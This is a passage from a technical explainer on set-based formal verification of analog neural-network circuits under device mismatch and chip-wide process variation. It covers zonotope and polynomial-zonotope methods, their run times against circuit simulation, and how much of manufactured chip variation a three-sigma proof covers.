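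The mistake probably has little effect on the results, even if the software also contains it. In a hidden neuron, the printed term is large enough for all positive values, and the next ReLU sets negative values to zero whether or not their error is included. The mistake can matter only at outputs not followed by a ReLU, where the printed formula may set a lower bound too high. Even there, it could lead to a false proof of correct classification only if the correct class had a negative lower bound and all other classes were lower still.

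### Relaxing the ReLU

A ReLU leaves its input unchanged if the input's range is entirely positive, and returns zero if the range is entirely negative. A zonotope can represent both results exactly. If the range includes zero, the function bends within it, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the method replaces the function with a straight line plus an error term.

Suppose the input is x = 0.2 + 0.4e, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. The ReLU returns 0 at the lower end and 0.6 at the upper end. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and lies above the ReLU in between. The gap is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.15. Moving the line down by half the gap gives

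ReLU(x) = 0.75x + 0.075, with an error of at most 0.075 either way

For a general range from l to u, the slope is u/(u − l), and the offset and the error are both −l·u/(2(u − l)). The error receives a new noise symbol e′, so the neuron's output becomes 0.225 + 0.3e + 0.075e′, which lies between −0.15 and 0.6. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so no chip could produce the negative values in this range. Every such relaxation enlarges the set a little, and later layers may amplify the excess.

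When the input is a single known image, each first-layer neuron in this model has a fixed designed value h′, and an error below 100% cannot change that value's sign. Relaxation is therefore needed only from the second layer on.

In the last step, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues check whether the range of the correct output lies above all the others. This comparison again discards the shared noise symbols. If the correct output is 1 + 0.3e and its rival is 0.6 + 0.3e, the ranges overlap between 0.7 and 0.9, even though the correct output is always 0.4 higher. Subtracting the two outputs before computing the range would prove the classification and would take only one more affine map.

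### Splitting with decision diagrams

The paper's second algorithm avoids the ReLU relaxation by treating the two sides of the bend separately, using affine arithmetic decision diagrams. Affine arithmetic means calculating with a centre and noise terms, and the diagram is a tree that records which case applies where.

Take x = 0.2 + 0.4e again. It is positive if e is above −0.5 and negative if e is below. The algorithm creates a branch for each case. The output is exactly 0.2 + 0.4e in the first branch and exactly 0 in the second, so neither needs an error term. Each branch then continues through the following layers and keeps its condition on e. The final enclosure is the union of all the branches' final sets.

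With n ReLUs of uncertain sign, the tree can have up to 2ⁿ branches, or about a thousand for 10 ReLUs and a billion for 30. Some branches are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. For example, a second neuron with the value 0.3 + 0.4e changes sign at e = −0.75, so it is always positive in the branch where e exceeds −0.5. The two neurons therefore create three branches instead of four. In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially.

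The test networks were small enough for this not to matter. Both have a single hidden layer, whose signs are certain by the argument above, so signs can be uncertain only at the final ReLU, which the circuit applies to its three outputs for the iris flowers and ten for the digits. On these networks, the decision diagrams verified a few more inputs than zonotopes did and were slightly faster.

The result is still not exact, because the algorithm bounds the product of mismatch and neuron value in the same way as the zonotope method. For this particular model, that approximation is avoidable in principle. Each noise symbol appears only once in the calculation for a given input. If h′ is positive, saying that h = h′·(1 + a·e) for some e between −1 and 1 is the same as saying that

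(1 − a)·h′ ≤ h ≤ (1 + a)·h′

and for negative h′ the two bounds change places. These conditions contain no products of unknowns. A mixed-integer linear solver, a standard type of optimisation program that handles linear conditions and yes-or-no choices, could therefore decide the question exactly for small networks. The trick fails for questions about how a single chip handles several inputs, because the same noise symbols then appear in every calculation.

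Exact verification will probably remain slow for larger networks. Mismatch in the first layer gives the rest of the network a box of possible inputs, and checking a ReLU network over a box of inputs is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Random errors in the weights, like those on a real chip, do not always remove this difficulty. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) constructs networks with weights between −1 and 1 that remain hard to verify after every weight and bias has received random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so hard cases need not depend on contrived coincidences among the weights. The proof uses the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently. It concerns specially constructed networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks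 are usually hard to verify.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies whether a network stays safe when each weight can take any value in its own interval. For ReLU networks, this can be as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers, a problem that researchers think is beyond mixed-integer linear solvers. Narrower tolerances do not make the problem easier, because an uncertain weight still multiplies an uncertain value.

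Wurm identifies analog accelerators as this setting, but the proof requires an uncertain parameter that acts on two connections at once. Wurm leaves open the case where each parameter acts on only one, which includes independent mismatch in a fully connected network because every connection has its own transistors. In that case, as the inequality above shows, the product isn't a real obstacle when verification covers one input at a time. The theorem is more relevant to variation that all devices on a chip share and to convolutional layers that reuse one stored weight in many places.

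### Certification against weight perturbation

The idea of proving that a network tolerates changed weights predates its use on analog circuits. Most verification research assumes fixed weights and studies how much an attacker may alter the input. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead computed how far weights may move before the network can give a wrong answer. Their intended applications were attacks that alter stored weights and the rounding of weights to a few bits.

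Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a simpler bound that needs no optimisation step. It limits the change in the margin, the lead of the correct output over a rival. Suppose every weight in one hidden layer may be off by up to ε. The margin then changes by at most

ε · ‖z‖₁ · R · R′ · … · ‖w_c − w_j‖₁

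The first two factors bound the error of a single neuron in the perturbed layer, since ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the values that enter it. Each later hidden layer contributes a factor R, the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons. The last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights.

If only the output layer varies, the bound is 2ε·‖z‖₁. With inputs that sum to 4 and weights that may be off by 0.02, the margin can shrink by as much as 0.16, and some combination of errors reaches that limit. The bounds are much looser for errors in earlier layers. Two later hidden layers with R = 5 multiply the error bound by 25, which assumes that every neuron is as sensitive as the worst one and that no errors cancel. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) calls these bounds pessimistic for this reason. It instead derives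 a formula for the smallest change in the weights that alters the network's answer.

Set-based methods reduce this pessimism by tracking how errors depend on each other. NNV, an open-source verification tool from Vanderbilt University, now includes ModelStar, a set-based method for uncertain weights. ModelStar uses star sets, which are zonotopes whose noise symbols can also be subject to linear constraints. If the input is fixed and only one layer varies, that layer's values depend linearly on the uncertain weights, so the star set describes them exactly. When several layers vary, the values involve products of uncertain weights, and ModelStar computes an enclosure instead of the exact set.

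*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared ModelStar with both older methods on a digit classifier with five hidden layers and 2,304 hidden neurons, perturbing one layer at a time. When each weight in the fourth layer could be off by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits, ModelStar proved that 69 out of 100 images would still be classified correctly. The method of Weng and colleagues proved this for 13. The remaining images are undecided.

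These perturbations are small for analog hardware. Weights in the 130 nm circuit run from −1.9375 to 1.9375, so 0.2% of the range is about 0.008. A 5% error in an analog weight of 1.25 is 0.0625, eight times as much. Mismatch also affects every layer at once, and Tumlin and colleagues report that ModelStar slows down considerably when wide layers or several layers vary. However, their network is more than a hundred times larger than the analog ones, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

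The bounds by Weng, Tsai and their colleagues also allow the same absolute error for a whole group of weights, including those that are zero. In the analog neuron, a weight of zero switches off all the output transistors, so it adds practically no current and no error. ModelStar accepts a separate interval for each weight, so a designer could set each error in proportion to its weight. This would also correct the weakness of the 2025 formula when positive and negative currents cancel, because every connection would have its own error. It would need one noise symbol per connection instead of one per neuron. For the small digit network, with 196 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that means 2,060 symbols instead of 20.

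The Frankfurt and Munich groups have since studied shared process variation alone, leaving its combination with mismatch to future work (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026, *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*). For comparison, they also adapted the zonotope method to shared variation, and the resulting enclosure crossed the decision boundary in their Iris example.

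## How does set-based verification bound variation shared by a whole chip?

The zonotope method for mismatch gives every neuron its own noise symbol, and for a given input each symbol enters the calculation once. Shared variation, such as a slightly thick oxide across a wafer, instead changes the weights in every layer of the network by amounts that depend on the same unknown number. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights, so the output contains the square of that number after two layers and the cube after three.

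*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for moving systems. One example is a car with an unknown but constant turning rate. The places it can reach form a curved region, because a car that turned left at the start is still turning left at the end. A car that could change its turning rate at every moment could reach more places. A chip is like the car with the constant rate, because its oxide is equally thick in every layer of the network. A method that lets the thickness differ between layers will include outputs that no chip produces.

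### An example with one unknown

In a small example circuit, two weights, w₁ and w₂, are each designed to equal 1. On the manufactured chip, both equal 1 + d, where the shared error d lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The circuit multiplies an input of 1 by w₁, multiplies the result by w₂, and then subtracts the first product, so its output is w₁·w₂ − w₁.

The interval method bounds each weight between 0.8 and 1.2, so their product lies between 0.64 and 1.44. Subtracting w₁ then gives a range from −0.56 to 0.64. The lower end uses w₁ = 0.8 in the product but w₁ = 1.2 in the subtraction.

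A zonotope keeps track of d. The output is

(1 + d)² − (1 + d) = d + d²

but a zonotope has no way to store d². It replaces this term, which lies between 0 and 0.04, with 0.02 and a new noise symbol that can add or subtract another 0.02. The range becomes −0.20 to 0.24. The true range of d + d² is −0.16 to 0.24. At its lower end, the zonotope combines d = −0.2 with d² = 0, while any chip with d = −0.2 has d² = 0.04.

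Giving each weight its own independent error would also be sound, because equal errors are among the combinations it covers, but the output range would be even wider, from −0.24 to 0.24.

The gap of 0.04 after two weights grows with depth. When a signal passes through three weights of 1 + d in a row, its lowest possible value is 0.8³ = 0.512. A zonotope that replaces the squares after each multiplication gives a lower bound of 0.392, so the gap triples to 0.12.

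### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope stores the powers and products that an ordinary zonotope has to replace. Matthias Althoff introduced the idea in 2013, and Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, developed the version that the analog verifiers use. It is a set of the form

PZ = { c + m₁·g₁ + … + m_h·g_h + β₁·k₁ + … + β_q·k_q : every α and β in [−1, 1] }

where each m is a product of powers of the unknowns α₁, …, α_p, such as α₁² or α₁³α₂. As before, c is the centre, and the generators g and k list how far each term can move each neuron. A table of exponents records which powers belong to which generator. The α's can appear in many terms, which is how the set represents dependence. Each β appears in one term only, to the first power. If every m is a single α to the first power, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

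In the example, d is 0.2α, and the output is 0.2α + 0.04α². The polynomial zonotope has a centre of 0 and two generators, 0.2 with exponent 1 and 0.04 with exponent 2. It contains exactly the values that chips can produce.

The set's shape also changes. If we plot w₁ against w₁·w₂ for every possible chip, the points lie on a short piece of a parabola. A zonotope can only cover this curve with a solid polygon, while a polynomial zonotope can represent it exactly.

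Each α carries an identifier, a number that stays with it from layer to layer, so the program can match sets that depend on the same unknown. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding sets. The exact sum matches the identifiers, while the Minkowski sum treats all the unknowns as unrelated. With matching identifiers, subtracting w₁ = 1 + 0.2α from w₁·w₂ = 1 + 0.4α + 0.04α² leaves 0.2α + 0.04α². Without them, the program would again get the interval result, from −0.56 to 0.64, even though both sets were exact before the subtraction.

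"Sparse" in the title of the 2019 paper means that this version stores generators only for the combinations of unknowns that occur. Althoff's original version stored a generator for every combination up to a chosen degree. For 20 unknowns and degree 10, that is about 30 million generators, even for a set that needs only one.

### A polynomial for each weight

The neuron has more than 50 transistor parameters, and a general third-degree polynomial in all of them would have over 23,000 coefficients, compared with ten for a polynomial in two variables. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the two parameters that most strongly affect the neuron's output in their sensitivity analysis. They scale each one to run from −1 to 1 over the variation set and call the scaled parameters α₁ and α₂.

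The team then fits a separate third-degree polynomial to the simulated neuron for each of the 64 weight codes, because each code responds differently to shared variation. A further symbol, α₃, stands for the remainder, the part of the variation that the two dominant parameters do not explain. In outline, each weight has the form

w = q(α₁, α₂) + r·α₃

where q is the fitted polynomial and r the size of the remainder.

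This model places the error in each weight, before the currents are added, so it avoids the 2025 formula's weakness when positive and negative currents cancel. Weights of 1 and −1 have different polynomials because the negative weight's current passes through an extra mirror, so their sum can differ from zero in the model, as it can on a real chip. However, the sign of a first-layer neuron may now be uncertain even for a known input, so the ReLU relaxation may have to start one layer earlier.

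### Multiplying sets layer by layer

Each layer now multiplies a set of signals by a set of weights, and both sets depend on the same unknowns. The 2026 method uses a multiplication rule from *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024). That paper deals with networks that process graphs in which some connections may or may not exist. The same uncertain graph acts on the signals in several successive steps, much as shared variation acts on every layer of a chip.

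The rule multiplies every term of one set by every term of the other and adds the exponents. Suppose that a weight of 1.25 becomes 1.25 + 0.10α₁ + 0.02α₁² and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.03α₁. A signal of 1 that passes through both becomes

0.625 + 0.0875α₁ + 0.013α₁² + 0.0006α₁³

This is exact and requires no new symbol, but it can increase the number of generators. If one set has h₁ generators and the other has h₂, the product can have on the order of h₁·h₂. In the graph networks of Ladner and colleagues, the number of generators therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps that use the uncertain graph.

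An analog chip is an easier case because it has few shared unknowns. Two general third-degree polynomials in α₁ and α₂ have ten terms each, so multiplying them gives 100 products, but many of these have the same powers of α₁ and α₂. Merging them leaves at most 28 terms. With a third layer, the maximum is 55, compared with 1,000 without merging. The remainder symbol and the errors from ReLU relaxation add more terms. If there are still too many, the program can enclose the smaller terms in a simpler set, which reduces computation but makes the enclosure looser.

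For a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, the method again needs an approximation and an error term. Polynomial zonotopes allow a curve in place of the straight line. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use the parabola

u·(x − l)² / (u − l)²

for inputs between l and u. For the range from −0.2 to 0.6, the straight line needed an error term 0.15 wide, and the parabola needs about 0.10. If the range is symmetric about zero, the parabola halves the width. It does badly on lopsided ranges, though. From −0.1 to 1, its error is more than twice as wide as the line's.

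Squaring a set also creates new terms from products of the existing ones, which a straight line does not do. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore fitted parabolas only in the first two layers, and straight lines in the rest, for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers.

### Checking the output set

After the last layer, the program checks whether the enclosure contains any output that violates the specification. The 2026 paper checks this using the lowest and highest values of each output, as the 2025 paper did.

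Finding these values is harder than for an ordinary zonotope, where the program only adds up the sizes of the generators. Kochdumper and colleagues give a fast rule that bounds each term separately. A term whose exponents are all even lies between zero and its generator, and any other term lies between its generator and the generator's negative. For 0.2α + 0.04α², the rule gives a range from −0.20 to 0.24, the same as the zonotope's, so the tighter set does not yield a tighter range.

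Splitting the range of α recovers most of the lost precision. If the program halves the range and applies the rule to each part, it bounds the output between −0.17 and 0 for negative α and between −0.01 and 0.24 for positive α. The combined lower limit is −0.17, close to the true −0.16. The program can now verify a specification that requires an output above −0.18.

This is not guaranteed to work quickly for large sets. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking a polynomial zonotope against a single linear condition is NP-hard, even when every term is a product of just two unknowns. The error of the fast bound has no upper limit, and a split can increase it. In one small example, the sum of the two outputs never falls below 2, but bounding each term separately and adding the results gives a lower limit of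 −2. The paper also reports a set for which the splitting procedure was still far from the true boundary after more than an hour. That procedure came from CORA, the toolbox in which Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues wrote their 2025 zonotope verifier.

These results are less worrying for variation shared by a whole chip. The hardness proof requires many unknowns that multiply each other, and the fitted model has only three shared symbols, α₁, α₂ and α₃. If the method relaxes every ReLU with a straight line, the remaining symbols never multiply each other. Fixing the three shared symbols would then leave an ordinary zonotope, whose bounds are easy to compute. A program would only have to split the ranges of those three symbols, and splitting each range into ten parts gives 1,000 small problems. This argument fails if the ReLU approximations are parabolas, or if a more detailed model has dozens of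 shared parameters.

### The comparison on Iris

The 2026 paper's adapted zonotope method had to limit the fitted model to first-degree terms because a zonotope cannot represent powers. Its enclosure crossed the decision boundary in the Iris example, which used a network with 4 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. The polynomial enclosure for the same input was much smaller and stayed on the correct side, which verified the input.

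The zonotope method fails because the zonotope itself contains points where the wrong class wins. Subtracting the two outputs before computing the range, instead of comparing the classes' ranges separately, would not have helped.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the sets, because the linear version has both a simpler set and a poorer fitted model. A straight line needs a larger remainder to cover a curved response. For example, when the threshold of a single subthreshold transistor is within 15 mV of nominal, the best straight line misses the exponential current curve by up to 5% of the designed current, and the best third-degree polynomial misses it by about 0.02%. The neuron responds differently from a single transistor, but its simulated outputs also vary nonlinearly with the dominant parameters.

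A zonotope method could start from the third-degree fit and replace the powers only when it multiplies, as in the example with d². Comparing that version with the other two would separate the two causes. The published comparison does show that the simple extension of the mismatch method fails on an input that the polynomial method can verify, but one input is not enough to tell how often this happens.

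### Convolutional layers

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues left convolutional layers to future work in 2025, and the 2026 paper includes them. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The paper's digit network applies one 7 by 7 filter to images of 14 by 14 pixels. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and stays within the image, it has 64 positions.

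We can write this layer as a matrix with 64 rows and 196 columns, where every row contains the same 49 weights and all other entries are zero. The set multiplication then works as it does for a fully connected layer. The repeated weights suit the method because shared variation changes every copy of a weight by the same amount. The model is therefore the same whether the chip has 64 physical copies of the filter or uses one copy 64 times.

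The effect of device mismatch would depend heavily on whether the circuit has sixty-four copies of the filter or reuses one. Separate copies have independent errors, which partly cancel when a later neuron adds up the results, while a reused copy has the same error at every position. An extension that combines device mismatch with chip-wide variation would therefore need to account for how the circuit implements the filter.

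### One remainder for all weights

The 2026 paper appears to use a single remainder symbol, α₃, in all 64 weight polynomials. If so, the remainders can only move the weights together in one fixed pattern. The nearly 50 parameters that the sensitivity analysis set aside need not follow that pattern. One of them might raise the weight for one code and lower it for another.

Suppose a neuron subtracts a signal with a weight of 1 from one with a weight of 1.25. Both signals equal 1, and each weight has a remainder of up to 0.03. With one shared symbol, the remainders cancel:

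(1.25 + 0.03α₃) − (1 + 0.03α₃) = 0.25

On a real chip, the first weight could be 0.03 too low and the second 0.03 too high, which gives 0.19. If the specification required more than 0.22, the method would verify the circuit even though this chip fails. The method would still be sound, because its proof is correct for the fitted model, but the model would not conform to the circuit.

Simulating one weight at a time cannot reveal this problem, because each weight stays within its own remainder. A conformance test has to simulate several weights on the same virtual chip and check the differences between them. The paper's simulations of complete networks do this indirectly. For the inputs it shows, the polynomial enclosures contained at least 99% of the simulated chips, so the shared remainder probably does little harm there. This evidence is limited because random chips seldom reach the worst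 combination of remainders, and the slack from relaxing the ReLUs may hide an error elsewhere in the model.

A safer model would give each of the 64 codes its own remainder symbol. It would cover every combination of remainders within their limits, including many that no chip has, so the enclosure would be larger. It would also have 66 shared unknowns instead of 3. After two layers, the remainder symbols alone could form 2,080 different products of two, and checking the output by splitting every range would become impractical.

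## How do the run times compare, and where does the difference come from?

Both papers on analog networks compare their verifiers with Monte Carlo simulation in Cadence Spectre. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) claim to shorten testing "from days to milliseconds". Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) claim to cut the time from up to a day to seconds. The table gives the published times and their ratios. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Breast Cancer is the tumour classifier with a single output.

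| Variation | Network | Formal method | Spectre (s) | Formal (s) | Ratio | Ratio with setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (2025) | Iris | Zonotope | 7,935 | 0.265 | 29,900 | 105 |
| Mismatch (2025) | Iris | Decision diagram | 7,935 | 0.181 | 43,800 | 105 |
| Mismatch (2025) | MNIST | Zonotope | 162,815 | 0.763 | 213,000 | 2,140 |
| Mismatch (2025) | MNIST | Decision diagram | 162,815 | 0.444 | 367,000 | 2,150 |
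| Shared (2026) | Breast Cancer | Polynomial zonotope | 5,479.72 | 9.50 | 577 | 7.5 |
| Shared (2026) | Iris | Polynomial zonotope | 865.64 | 1.15 | 753 | 1.2 |
| Shared (2026) | MNIST | Polynomial zonotope | 29,592.60 | 1.77 | 16,700 | 41 |
| Shared (2026) | MNIST, convolutional | Polynomial zonotope | 84,409 | 3.37 | 25,000 | 117 |

Setup is the time needed to fit the neuron model, and it also consists of Monte Carlo simulation. For mismatch, simulating two connected neurons took 75.3 seconds. For shared variation, simulating a single neuron with each of the 64 weight codes, once for positive and once for negative input, took 12 minutes. That figure may not include the sensitivity analysis that selects the two dominant parameters. The convolutional network also needs its own coefficients, so its setup may take longer than the time used in the table.

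Checking one Iris flower under shared variation takes 721 seconds with the formal method, including setup, and 866 seconds with simulation, so setup removes nearly all of the formal method's advantage. But the fit made during setup applies to every input and to every network built from the same neuron. At the published rates, checking 100 digits would take 34 days in Spectre and 15 minutes with the formal method, including setup. A designer who changes the neuron circuit has to repeat the 12-minute setup, which is still short compared with simulating whole networks again.

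It is unclear from the 2025 table whether its times cover one input or a whole test set. Comparing them with the 2026 times, which are per input, doesn't resolve this, even though both papers use the same model of server and the same sizes for the Iris and fully connected MNIST networks. If the 2025 times are also per input, the simulations took 9 times as long as in 2026 for Iris and 5.5 times as long for MNIST. If the 2025 times cover all 75 flowers and 100 digits, the simulations took about an eighth as long per input as in 2026 for Iris and an eighteenth as long for MNIST. The ratios without setup are the same in both cases, provided the simulation and the verification covered the same inputs.

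### Differences in hardware and sample size

Spectre ran on a server with two 16-core Xeon processors, and the verifiers ran on home computers. It is unclear whether the server gave Monte Carlo an advantage, because neither paper states how many of the 32 cores the simulations used. If they used only one, spreading the samples over all 32 could cut the Spectre times by up to a factor of 32. The server's processors also date from 2016, so each core is probably slower than a core in either home computer.

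The ratios also depend on the number of samples, which is 1,000 per input in the 2026 comparison. With 100 samples, which is plenty for estimating an average, every ratio that excludes setup time would be ten times smaller. A designer looking for rare failures would need far more than 1,000, which would increase the ratios.

None of this accounts for a factor of 10,000 or more. The largest difference is that Spectre simulates every transistor in a network, up to 100,000 according to the 2026 paper, while the verifiers use the fitted model.

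### Sampling the fitted model

Running the same 1,000 Monte Carlo samples on the fitted model itself would separate the effect of the formula from that of the sets. Neither paper reports this test, but its run time is easy to estimate.

The fully connected MNIST network has 196 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so one pass takes 196 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 2,060 multiplications. Under shared variation, a program must also calculate the weights of each simulated chip. It evaluates 64 third-degree polynomials for each of the two layers, with ten terms per polynomial, which adds roughly 1,300 multiplications. A thousand samples therefore take about 3.3 million multiplications. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications per second, a modest rate today, would finish in 3.3 milliseconds.

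| MNIST, shared variation, one input | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples in Spectre (measured) | 29,593 s |
| 1,000 samples of the fitted model (estimated) | 0.0033 s |
| Polynomial zonotope on the fitted model (measured) | 1.77 s |

On these figures, replacing the circuit with the fitted model makes sampling about 9 million times faster, but using sets instead of samples on that model then takes about 500 times longer. Together, these effects give the published ratio of 16,700. The estimate leaves out the overhead of a real program, but even if that made sampling a hundred times slower, it would still be faster than the polynomial zonotope. The fitted model therefore accounts for the whole speed-up over 1,000 Spectre samples. Including setup time doesn't change this, because sampling the fitted model requires the same 12 minutes of fitting.

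A successful proof with sets rules out failures for every chip in the variation set, including those between the samples. In the 1.77 seconds that the polynomial zonotope takes, a program could draw about 500,000 samples from the fitted model. If none failed, the 3/n rule would only bound the failure rate under that model at 6 in a million.

For networks this small, one could get a similar guarantee without sets. Take the mismatch model and a known image. The lead of the correct output over one rival depends on 12 noise symbols, ten for the hidden neurons and two for the outputs. If all but one of the symbols are fixed, the lead changes along a straight line, so its lowest value must occur where every symbol is at one end of its range. There are 2¹² = 4,096 such corners. Checking them for all nine rivals means about 37,000 evaluations, and the answer is exact for the model. (The final ReLU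 does not affect it, as long as the program also checks that the correct output stays positive.)

The shared-variation model has only three unknowns, so a program could try every combination of 100 values for each. That would mean simulating a million chips, which would take about three seconds. A grid does not prove anything about the points between its nodes, but a smooth function of three variables is unlikely to behave very differently there.

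These shortcuts stop working as the number of unknowns grows. If every connection in the digit network had its own mismatch, comparing two outputs would involve 1,980 noise symbols and 2¹⁹⁸⁰ corners, but a zonotope would need only 1,980 generators, which a laptop can handle. In deeper networks, hidden neurons can also change sign within the variation set, and the lowest value may then lie between the corners. The sets are therefore more useful for larger problems than for the ones with published timings.

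### The cost of a one-in-a-million claim

The difference in run time between simulating the circuit and using its fitted model matters most for rare failures. By the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million samples without a failure. At 29.6 seconds per sample, the MNIST network would take the server about 2.8 years for a single image. The convolutional network would take 8 years, and the small Iris network 30 days.

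The samples are independent, so 100 such servers would finish the MNIST run in about ten days. That is expensive but possible for a final check of one input. It is hardly practical for 100 inputs, or for a circuit that changes every week, unless the designer accepts the assumptions behind the faster methods for rare failures.

Sampling the fitted model 3 million times would take about ten seconds, but the bound would hold for the real circuit only if the model conforms to the circuit.

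### How the cost grows with the network

The published Spectre times suggest that simulation time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights. The 2026 time per sample works out at 15.5 milliseconds per weight for the Iris network (56 weights), 14.3 for the tumour classifier (384 weights) and 14.4 for the fully connected MNIST network (2,060 weights). If this trend continued, a network with a million weights would take about four hours per sample, and 1,000 samples would take five and a half months on the same server. The time to sample the fitted model also grows in proportion to the number of weights, but is far shorter.

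The verifier's times follow a different pattern. The tumour classifier took 9.50 seconds, more than five times as long as the MNIST network, though it has less than a fifth as many weights. It has three layers of weights instead of two, so the shared unknowns are multiplied together once more. Its signal also varies strongly, so more neurons may have an uncertain sign, and each of those adds an error term. The convolutional network is larger but took only 3.37 seconds, and its outputs varied much less. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the data cover only four networks.

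Passing an ordinary zonotope with p generators through a layer takes about as much computation as passing p + 1 samples, one for the centre and one for each generator. In the mismatch model of the MNIST network, a known image enters the first layer with no generators, and ten generators enter the second. The total is about 3,000 multiplications, which take microseconds. Most of the measured 0.763 seconds must have gone into something else, probably software overhead, so we can learn little from the 2025 times about how the method scales.

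In a network with seven layers of 250 neurons, each neuron can add one generator for its mismatch and another for its ReLU. By this count, a full verification pass takes at most about as much computation as 1,500 Monte Carlo samples. The work grows faster than for a single sample but stays manageable.

Loose bounds are the more serious problem. The overestimate from relaxing ReLUs builds up with depth, and in a deep network the bounds may be too loose to verify anything. Splitting the problem into cases tightens them, but exact verification is NP-hard. The number of cases can grow exponentially, as it can with decision diagrams, while Monte Carlo has no comparable worst case.

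### The sizes that verifiers handle

Worst-case run times can be a poor guide to practice. The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has tested them on common problems since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where they are too loose. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's 2026 results. "Solved" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

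| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

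The collision-avoidance problems once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within the time limit. Network size doesn't reliably predict difficulty. The largest network in the table was easier for α,β-CROWN than the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, while the transformer problems change every pixel and leave out cases that a simple method can prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for caution, because this benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs and ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

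The organisers describe an experiment in which the winner, α,β-CROWN, was run on six convolutional networks trained specifically to be verifiable. Of 60,000 problems, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the wider networks, 14% were undecided.

CORA, the toolbox behind the analog verifiers, came sixth in 2026. It solved 140 of 180 problems on networks with 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, so it can handle networks hundreds of times larger than the analog ones, at least in this kind of test. Its team also entered it for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, but the results list none that it solved.

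However, according to their descriptions, the competition's benchmarks vary the input and keep the weights fixed. In the vision-transformer problems, each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, or 0.4%. Process variation adds uncertainty in every layer, often of several per cent. Verifying a 138-million-parameter network against small input changes is therefore no evidence that an analog version could be verified against process variation.

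Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the small size of their networks to the circuit, where variation becomes too large for useful predictions as networks grow. The output of their tumour classifier already varies widely after three layers. They cite the 2025 competition to argue that the verification method is not the limit. If they are right, larger analog networks would first need neurons that vary less, and a faster verifier would do little to extend the method to them.

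## What share of manufactured chips does each result cover?

A proof applies only to chips inside the variation set. Both papers on analog networks use sets that extend up to three sigma either side of nominal, which can cover nearly all chips or very few, depending on how many variation parameters the model has.

### How much a three-sigma range contains

If a single parameter follows a normal distribution, 99.73% of chips lie within three sigma of nominal. With two independent parameters, a chip has to be within range on both, so the share falls to 0.9973², or 99.46%. With n such parameters, it is 0.9973ⁿ.

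| Independent parameters | Chips within 2 sigma on all | Chips within 3 sigma on all | Range needed to hold 99% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 99.73% | 2.6 sigma |
| 2 | 91.1% | 99.46% | 2.8 sigma |
| 20 | 39% | 94.7% | 3.5 sigma |
| 100 | 0.9% | 76% | 3.9 sigma |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 6.7% | 4.4 sigma |

Correlation between normal parameters can only raise these shares. The last column grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. But going from 3 to 4.4 sigma makes every allowed error almost 50% larger, so a proof is harder to obtain. The 4.4 sigma figure also depends on the distribution still being normal that far out, where any given parameter falls on only one chip in 100,000.

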